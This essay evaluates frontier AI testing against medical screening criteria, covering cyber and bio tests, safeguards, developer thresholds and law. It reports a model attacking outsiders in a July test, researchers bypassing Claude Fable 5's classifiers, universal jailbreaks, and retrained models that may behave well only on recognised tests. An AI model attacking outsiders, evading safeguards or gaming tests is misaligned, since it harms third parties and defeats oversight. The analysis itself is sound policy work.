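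A realistic test for weapons capabilities may also draw on classified government knowledge, and the result may show an adversary what is possible. This could explain why the US government has reportedly asked to test new models before Britain does. At least one model has gone without the British test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A government may understandably want to learn of a new means of attack before anyone else, even an ally. But developers often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, so a government that tests second may get no time at all. If that happened to Britain, its users would depend on American tests, whose results the US government might not be free to share. Two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time or by agreeing beforehand which findings to exchange.

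Testers have to worry about liability, one of the questions the July incidents raised, according to The Record. OpenAI was both developer and tester in the Hugging Face case, so California had an obvious defendant. Responsibility is less clear when a public institute runs a company's model. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI gave it internet access and ran it without the usual filters. If the malicious code had gone into use, Anthropic and AISI could have blamed each other. A tester who expects to pay for such damage may decline to run the most realistic tests.

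### Consent from people nobody asked

The public's interest is its safety, and nobody asked the people the models attacked for their consent. AISI told those affected afterwards, with help from GitHub, which hosted the software project. Testers can tell people only if they notice the attack. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not discover it until August.

Informed choice is normal in related fields. A patient can refuse a colonoscopy, and a company that hires people to hack its computers agrees in advance which ones they may attack. AI testers cannot ask everyone with an internet connection for consent, but they don't need to if they confine the model so that an accident affects only the tester and the developer. If a test needs real systems, their owners can give permission.

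Some risk to outsiders will remain because containment can fail. Medicine has faced a similar problem of consent in emergency research, where patients may be unconscious. The US Food and Drug Administration allows some of these trials, but researchers must first consult the communities concerned and tell the public about the plan. The treatment must also have a prospect of directly benefiting the patients. For AI tests, a legislature or regulator could decide on the public's behalf how much risk is tolerable, and require prompt notification and compensation when something goes wrong.

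One argument for accepting the risk is that poorly tested models also endanger the public. The incidents revealed misconduct more severe than Anthropic's checks before release had led it to expect, and AISI argues that finding such behaviour is its purpose. AISI's later simulations produced the same behaviour without endangering anyone, but the testers knew what to simulate only after the accident. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. That is a good reason to invent stranger simulations rather than leave real people within a model's reach.

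### Verdicts on safety and acceptability

Biological tests have caused no publicly known accident of this kind. Most of them produce only text, and laboratory trials can use harmless materials. The main danger is that test questions, or answers from a model without safeguards, reach someone who would use them to cause harm. Such a leak could go unnoticed because copying text leaves fewer traces than attacking a computer.

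| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable test | Failed in July 2026; cannot yet be assessed under the new precautions | Met | Met for fully simulated tests; otherwise as for cyberattack |
| Quality assurance that keeps risks small | Failed in July 2026; cannot yet be assessed under the new precautions | Cannot yet be assessed | Met for fully simulated tests; otherwise as for cyberattack |
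| Informed choice, confidentiality and autonomy | Failed | Met for participants in trials | Met for fully simulated tests; otherwise failed |

AISI and Anthropic both stopped cyberattack tests they had previously considered acceptable, which is evidence for the first two failures. The new precautions have been in place for only a few months. Judging them would require testers to publish how many runs they carried out, how many times a model tried to reach outsiders, and how many of those attempts succeeded.

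However well the new precautions work, the tests still fail on informed choice. AISI may still connect a test to the internet if it can justify it, and Anthropic's rules also allow exceptions, but neither has described a way for the people such a test could reach to have a say.

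## Is there an effective treatment for a model that tests positive?

A safe and accurate test is useless if nobody can act on a bad result. Wilson and Jungner called it axiomatic that screening should begin only when the prospects for treatment are at least reasonable. They were more lenient about patients who are already ill, because a doctor owes them the accepted treatment even if it is unproven. But before anyone screens people without symptoms, researchers should find out by experiment whether early treatment improves the outlook.

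Wilson and Jungner asked whether treating a disease before symptoms appear changes its course, and whether treating the developed disease earlier than usual does. For an AI model, the equivalent questions are whether safeguards prevent harm from a capability that nobody has yet misused, and whether they work better before release than after.

### When a result changes nothing

A test can help only if people act on the result. If a developer would release a model without safeguards whatever the test showed, testing would not prevent any harm. It would only take time and money, and it might cause an accident.

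A test is equally useless if the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the result. Wilson and Jungner give the example of parasitic worms, which in some places infect almost everyone. Treating the whole population there can be cheaper than testing people first. Likewise, if nearly every new frontier model can hack, it makes sense to apply safeguards to all of them and use the tests to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

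The treatment also has to work. If a test detects 80% of dangerous models, and treatment prevents 10% of the harm each would have done, together they prevent 8% of the harm. A test that detected every dangerous model would raise this to 10%, whereas doubling the treatment's effectiveness would raise it to 16%.

Organizations other than the developer can also act on a positive result. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, software companies had a reason to search their own programs for flaws, and Anthropic gave some of them access to the model for that purpose.

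### Restricted access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

Whether this was worthwhile depends partly on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model did significantly better than its predecessors in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

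Those tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws it has been told about. Epoch AI found it less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, and older models might also have found many of these flaws if someone had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one flaw, of low severity.

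A seven-month lead suggests that restricting access can keep a capability rare for roughly that long, though in this case the period may have been shorter. OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos Preview's lead was based. Anthropic had already released a public version by then. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that it did so less than three months after considering all existing safeguards insufficient.

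Restricted access also becomes weaker as more people get it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers of access in October. Each additional organisation can protect more software, but an attacker could also steal one of its accounts, or an employee could misuse one. Vetting users also does not change a model's own tendencies. Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders in AISI's July test, was also a restricted model.

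Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. The best evidence that it helped is the repairs defenders made in the meantime.

### Protecting the targets

Repairing software protects the possible victims but doesn't change the model, much as a vaccine protects people from an infection without treating those who carry it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the programs, but were not yet counted as fixed. By this count, maintainers had repaired about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

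The accompanying dashboard, however, lists 629 repairs for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger showed 202. This may be partly because the ledger gives a flaw's details only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. VulnCheck's conclusion that repairs have stalled is based on the ledger, which gained only 15 repairs between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208.

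Cornelißen considers some of VulnCheck's criticism justified, but notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also fix flaws in their own software, and that the public figures don't include these fixes. The figures therefore cover only part of what Glasswing has achieved.

Even the higher figure leaves a large backlog. On 22 May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws awaiting repair has grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these are recent, since more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September. Anthropic explains that finders conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days to allow time for a repair.

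The main obstacle is that people have to check what the models find. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the company's bottleneck and offers maintainers a tool for scanning their own programs.

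This passes some of the work to maintainers, many of whom have little time for it. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were low-severity flaws and nine were still undecided. That is much worse than 94%, though curl is unusual because earlier tools had already found most of its easier flaws.

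The models also exaggerate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. If maintainers trusted Claude's ratings, they could spend time on minor flaws before fixing dangerous ones. Delay also wastes work, since someone had already repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

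There is little evidence yet about how many attacks the repairs prevent. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. But successful repairs would also lead to fewer attacks, because attackers gain little from a flaw that everyone has repaired. Repairs also help only the users who install them. Wilson and Jungner had a similar doubt about glaucoma treatment, which is long and unpleasant, because it was unclear how many patients kept it up.

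### Classifiers and weaker models

Anthropic's next treatment let it release a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June 2026. It released the less restricted Mythos 5 alongside it, and later split version 5.1 the same way. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a potentially dangerous request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user learns of the switch and usually still gets a useful reply. If the classifiers work, an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 can give.

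With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests. But those tests did not include attempts to get round the safeguards, which a real attacker would make. A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting round the safeguards on a whole class of dangerous requests. By late 2025, AISI's experts needed several hours to find one, about 40 times as long as in earlier tests, according to the technology news site UKTN (2025). They still succeeded against every system they tested. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international review from the same period, describes safeguards as improved but fragile against sophisticated attacks.

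Fable 5 seems to have been harder to break. Participants in an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic does not expect to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect an attempt before the jailbreak is widely used.

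By the same rule as for rare behaviour, even a thousand hours of testing without a success is compatible with one success every 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. That assumes attackers are no more skilled than the testers and have a constant chance of success. Many criminals would look for an easier method, but a state could spend that long. Such an attacker would also have to avoid detection. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

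Classifiers also have side effects. At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic had set them to send most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. In August it reduced the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten or loosen its classifiers after release.

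### Delay and withdrawal

Fable 5 is also one of the few frontier models that a developer has withdrawn. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

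General access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). However, the classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours and treat every copy within three weeks. It is weaker evidence that the withdrawal prevented harm. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers and deprived its users of a useful tool. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others can test one of the models it names, Kimi K2.7, because its weights are open.

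Developers have also delayed releases to prepare safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. No developer is publicly known to have permanently cancelled a finished frontier model because of a dangerous test result, so there is no evidence about how well cancellation works. Cancelling a model would stop attackers from using it, but not from using a competitor's.

### Removing the capability

A developer can try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, instead of guarding the ability once the model has it. Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

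With the treatment, the model failed 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. But this reversed only about a sixth of what Moonshot had gained since the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). The model probably remained so good at hacking because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill. Removing that skill too would ruin the model for most customers.

Filtering may work better where a danger depends on specialised data. In October 2026, AISI published a study of protein models, which are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Filtering their training data reduced the dangerous ability without doing much damage to their other abilities. However, the effect might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data.

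Fine-tuning is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because anyone who has the model and the missing material can try to restore a removed ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and much writing about cyberattacks is also public. Developers of closed models can prevent such fine-tuning, but they have less need to remove an ability because they can also use classifiers.

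### Retraining against bad tendencies

Classifiers and vetting are of little use if the danger comes from the model's own tendencies. The obvious treatment is to train the model to behave better, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that this can work well in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

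Training the model directly on cases like those in the test was less successful, because it improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Wilson and Jungner described a similar difficulty with diabetes. Doctors could treat the disease, but there was evidence that damage to the kidneys and nerves might continue despite treatment. A treatment can therefore improve the measurement used for diagnosis without preventing the harm.

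Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for new treatments. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This suggests that developers could soon have many more treatments. But the agents could improve a method only because they could measure each fault. It is also uncertain whether the methods would work on frontier models.

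Other evidence from Anthropic is more discouraging. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had no obvious reason to understate the company's success. Its statement is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, because they showed only that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, not that it usually does.

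The test results for OpenAI's models fit this pattern. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test but worse in AISI's simulations, though it is unclear how much of the difference between the two models came from training against this fault.

Retraining could make a propensity harder to detect. If developers train a model until it passes a test, it may learn to behave well only when it recognises similar tests. They can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. They can also monitor the model and stop it when it misbehaves. This limits the damage but leaves the propensity in place, so the monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use.

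### Before or after release?

A developer can still treat a closed model after release, which reduces the advantage of treating it earlier. Anthropic introduced its new classifier and loosened its biology safeguards after release, and both changes reached all users at once. But a developer cannot reverse an attack that happened before the treatment. Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation, and copy some of its abilities before the developer notices. Defenders benefit most from early action because they can get a head start on attackers only before the public has access.

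Nobody has tested in a randomised trial whether treating a model before release works better than treating it afterwards. That would be harder than testing whether a treatment works at all, because real attackers and defenders would have to face the same model at two different times. To test whether a treatment works, researchers could randomly assign teams of testers to a model with or without its safeguards and compare how far each team gets with a harmless stand-in for an attack.

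For an open-weight model, late treatment is impossible, because the developer can no longer update filters, revoke a user's access or shut the model down, as James Zhang points out. Most treatments stop working or become easy to undo:

| Treatment | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Restricted access | It ends |
| Classifiers and routing to a weaker model | Users can run the model without them |
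| Removal of a capability | It lasts until someone trains the capability back in |
| Retraining against a bad tendency | It lasts until someone trains the model differently |
| Delay or withdrawal | Delay has ended, and withdrawal leaves all existing copies in use |
| Protecting the targets | It continues to work |

As with phenylketonuria, treatment works only if it comes early, while the developer still controls the model. Protecting the targets is the exception because it doesn't depend on that control. A repaired program resists an attack whichever model the attacker uses, and a vaccine works whether or not AI helped to create the virus.

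An open-weight developer should also assume that someone will try to undo its treatment. OpenAI tried to allow for this by testing how an attacker might tamper with gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that publishing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available, as Zhang recounts, but published it in August 2025. The small gap between that model and other open-weight models may have made the additional risk seem acceptable, but OpenAI cannot reverse the release if that judgement was wrong.

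Keeping the weights private would have been a more certain treatment. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised this as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that governments have no clear procedure for imposing it. Keeping weights private also has a drawback, since outside researchers use open models to study safety and defenders can adapt them to their own systems.

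### Verdicts on treatment

The criterion requires measures known to reduce the danger. They need not remove it, just as few medical treatments cure every patient.

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Met | Met, on thinner evidence | Failed |
| Open-weight models | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Closed models meet the treatment criterion for cyberattack because classifiers resist most attempts to bypass them, developers can correct them after release, and restricted access gives defenders time to repair software. There is less evidence that closed models meet it for biological weapons, because Anthropic's most detailed results on jailbreaks concern hacking. A single failure could also matter more for biological weapons, because one successful conversation might supply the step an attacker was missing. A hacker usually needs a model's help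 repeatedly, which gives the developer several chances to notice.

Open-weight models fail this criterion because the most effective treatments require control that developers give up when they release the weights. Filtering had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its effect on protein models may not last. Open-weight models would pass if the effects of filtering survived determined fine-tuning. A developer can also withhold a dangerous model's weights, but the model is then closed.

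For loss of control, treatment of bad propensities does not meet the criterion in either kind of model. Retraining reduces faults that researchers can measure, but it often does little in situations unlike those used in training, where an unexpected fault would do the most damage. To meet the criterion, developers would have to show that retrained models also behave well in unfamiliar situations that the models cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

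## Is it agreed which results call for action?

A treatment is useful only if someone decides who should get it. This was difficult for diabetes in 1968, because blood sugar varies continuously, with no obvious line between health and disease. By a common criterion, people had diabetes if their blood contained more than 120 mg of sugar per 100 ml two hours after they swallowed 50 g of glucose. Wilson and Jungner report that this would make about 13% of adults in England and Wales diabetic. An American survey found that 15.5% of adults were at or above its threshold of 160 mg after one hour.

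When most values cluster around an average, as they seem to for blood sugar, far more people can be borderline than clearly ill. A small shift in the diagnostic cutoff can then classify many healthy people as ill.

Wilson and Jungner recommended strict criteria for diabetes, and thought a clear policy on whom to treat was especially important in a large programme. A family doctor can weigh a doubtful result against what they know about the patient. But if a programme sends doubtful results to doctors who had no part in setting its policy, some may fail to treat patients who need it, and others may treat healthy people for years.

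The abilities of AI models increase gradually, and each developer judges its own models. The 1968 principle that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat therefore requires developers to agree broadly on which results call for safeguards or delay. Under the 2008 criterion on objectives, they should also decide what the testing is meant to achieve before they see the results.

### Three thresholds for one danger

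Developers differ widely in how they treat AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats it as a danger because faster progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It is also relevant to loss of control, since AI systems might then do much of the research people rely on to judge whether those systems are safe.

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in September 2025:

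| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: the model is like a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: AI research is fully automated | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
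| Evidence | Observed or expected progress, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling | For Critical, a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Regular early-warning tests |
| Action | Security research, full logs of internal AI development, checks of the model's tendencies, outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

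If AI doubled the speed of progress, it could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level, which is five times the speed of 2024. Google DeepMind could decide either way, because its threshold uses the word "substantially", which has no fixed meaning. The companies also use different baselines. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

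Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, or ninefold together. At double the rate, the combined improvement in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The prescribed actions differ even more than the thresholds. OpenAI requires a halt at its Critical level. Anthropic commits to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic does not yet match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

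The developers disagree on whether to have a threshold for hacking at all. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. OpenAI has a threshold for hacking and delayed Astra's release after the model crossed it.

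The companies are much closer on biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High level both describe a model that gives people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons.

### How the thresholds have moved

A threshold set in advance is meant to prevent a developer from deciding, after an awkward result, that the result does not matter. That works only if the threshold stays where it is, or moves for good reasons. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. These are some of the main changes:

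| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Developers of a model must argue that it is well below the threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests; full assessments come every six months, not three | Stricter on proof, looser on frequency |
| May 2025 | Security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to meet its highest standards regardless of competitors; it must publish regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
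| April 2026 | Doubling refers to the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers | Looser than one reading of the old text |
| July 2026 | AI's contribution counts only if overall progress speeds up | Looser |

The February revision was the most important. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not prepare adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, so it has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

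In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including in response to less careful competitors. But that also means the earlier promise to pause was weaker than it appeared.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools doubled the speed of research just as other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. This argument is reasonable, but a developer in that position would still depend heavily on AI to do its research, which was one of the reasons for concern.

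Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation, so outsiders can at least see that a threshold has changed. It calls the April change a clarification and admits that the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### "Cannot rule out"

A test may show that a model is over a threshold or well below it, but often it shows neither. Developers then report that they "cannot rule out" the dangerous capability, and several treat the model as though it had tested positive.

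Under the 2024 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. A model close to a threshold therefore needed the safeguards even if Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them.

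The same difficulty later arose with automated research. In February, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

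Wilson and Jungner recommended the opposite for borderline patients. If doctors told these patients their results at all, they should presumably tell them that they were not diseased. The patient bears both the harm of a missed disease and the burden of unnecessary treatment, which for diabetes can last a lifetime. With an AI model, a missed danger could harm other people, possibly very many of them.

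A simple calculation shows when treating on suspicion makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *b* the benefit of treating a dangerous model, and *c* the cost of treating a safe one. Treatment is worthwhile on average if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If safeguards do 99 times as much good on a dangerous model as they do harm on a safe one, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. If they do only four times as much good, the chance has to be above 20%. Biological safeguards are probably closer to the first case, and cyber safeguards, which also hinder defenders, to the second. These ratios are illustrative, but because the threshold depends on the ratio, it would be a mistake to use one rule for all borderline results.

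The phrase "cannot rule out" omits the probability that this calculation needs. One developer may use it when it estimates a 2% chance of danger, and another when it estimates 60%. Readers also cannot tell from the phrase whether the model is worrying or the test was poor. A developer could tell them more by publishing a rough probability and stating what evidence would allow it to remove the safeguards.

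### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of developers' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

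Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make their frameworks much better by adopting existing practices.

Thresholds belong to the risk analysis and evaluation category, where the median was 17%. Copying the best practice on every criterion would have raised this to only 39%, the lowest such figure in the four categories. The figure for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, would have been 75%. Companies can borrow governance rules from other industries, but nobody yet has a good method for deciding how much risk from an AI model is acceptable.

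Every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most also kept considerable discretion over major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry while every company still met its own.

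Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers, and they based their criteria on a framework that some of them had helped to write. They caution that scoring involves subjective judgement and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. A low score therefore does not mean that a company is careless. But the study is good evidence that outsiders mostly cannot predict from a company's framework what it will do after a bad result. The scores date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

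### Just under two, or roughly two?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research came into dispute in 2026. The company concluded in its February risk report that the danger from such research was very low. METR argued in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more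 informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also published a broader assessment that day, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

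The estimate is far too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below two. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress, an acceleration of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of two. Accelerations of 1.1 and 2.9 would produce improvements of 11-fold and about 585-fold. A result of 1.97 is therefore borderline and needs watching, as does a patient with a blood sugar of 119 mg.

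Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern if rapid progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage.

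In November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August judgement had been wrong.

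Acting on expected progress is like treating a patient whose blood sugar is rising quickly but is still below the diagnostic threshold for diabetes. This is clearly useful when the latent stage is short, because safeguards take time to prepare. But the decision to act then depends on the company's own forecast. A developer that expected slower progress could delay the same decision, and outsiders would have little basis for objecting.

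Crossing the threshold changed less than one might expect, partly because Anthropic had already launched its long-term security projects by April. The clearest new duty is an outside review of any risk report on such models if the published version omits information readers need to assess the risk. This is useful because the public and private versions differed in August. But the policy requires Anthropic to slow down only if one of its two conditions about competitors applies.

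### What the law requires

Governments could set a common threshold for action, but most have left this to the companies. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that sets measurable tiers of risk and the safeguards planned for each. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The framework links results to actions, but each company proposes its own tiers.

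California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by their consequences, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It does not specify which test results indicate that a model could cause such harm. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

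Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is harder to break than a promise to pause at a particular score. New York and Illinois have followed California's example, and New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

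Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Californian approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. This is sensible while nobody knows the right threshold. Over time, the disclosures could show which thresholds give useful warnings, much as Wilson and Jungner hoped surveys would do for diabetes.

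The US federal government uses a different method for cyberattack capability. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, national security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who volunteer to participate are then asked to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to the first "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. When the administration completed the framework in August, an official gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

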